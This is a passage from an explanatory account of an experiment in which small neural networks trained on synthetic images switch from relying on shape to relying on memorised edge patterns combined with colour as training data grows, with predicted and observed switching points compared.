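In another version, random noise changed 15% of the labels, so shape alone could predict at most 85% of them correctly. Colour had no overall relation to the label, because which label a colour indicated depended on a hidden group, identified by a pattern at the edge of the image. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to get every label right. The prediction was that more data would eventually make networks rely less on shape, even though shape would remain the more reliable clue in new surroundings.

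The researchers estimated the area for each clue by training networks on images in which they had shuffled all the other clues. They also trained networks on different amounts of the original data, and checked which clue each network relied on by shuffling one clue at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. Across versions with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and their values were also close.

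Some agreement is expected, because this kind of network by definition learns a clue with a large area slowly. But the prediction also depended on balancing learning speed against accuracy correctly, and this was achieved without using the observed switching points. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating the area required training from scratch many times. They also switched clues gradually and used both for a while, whereas in the theory a network uses only one at a time.
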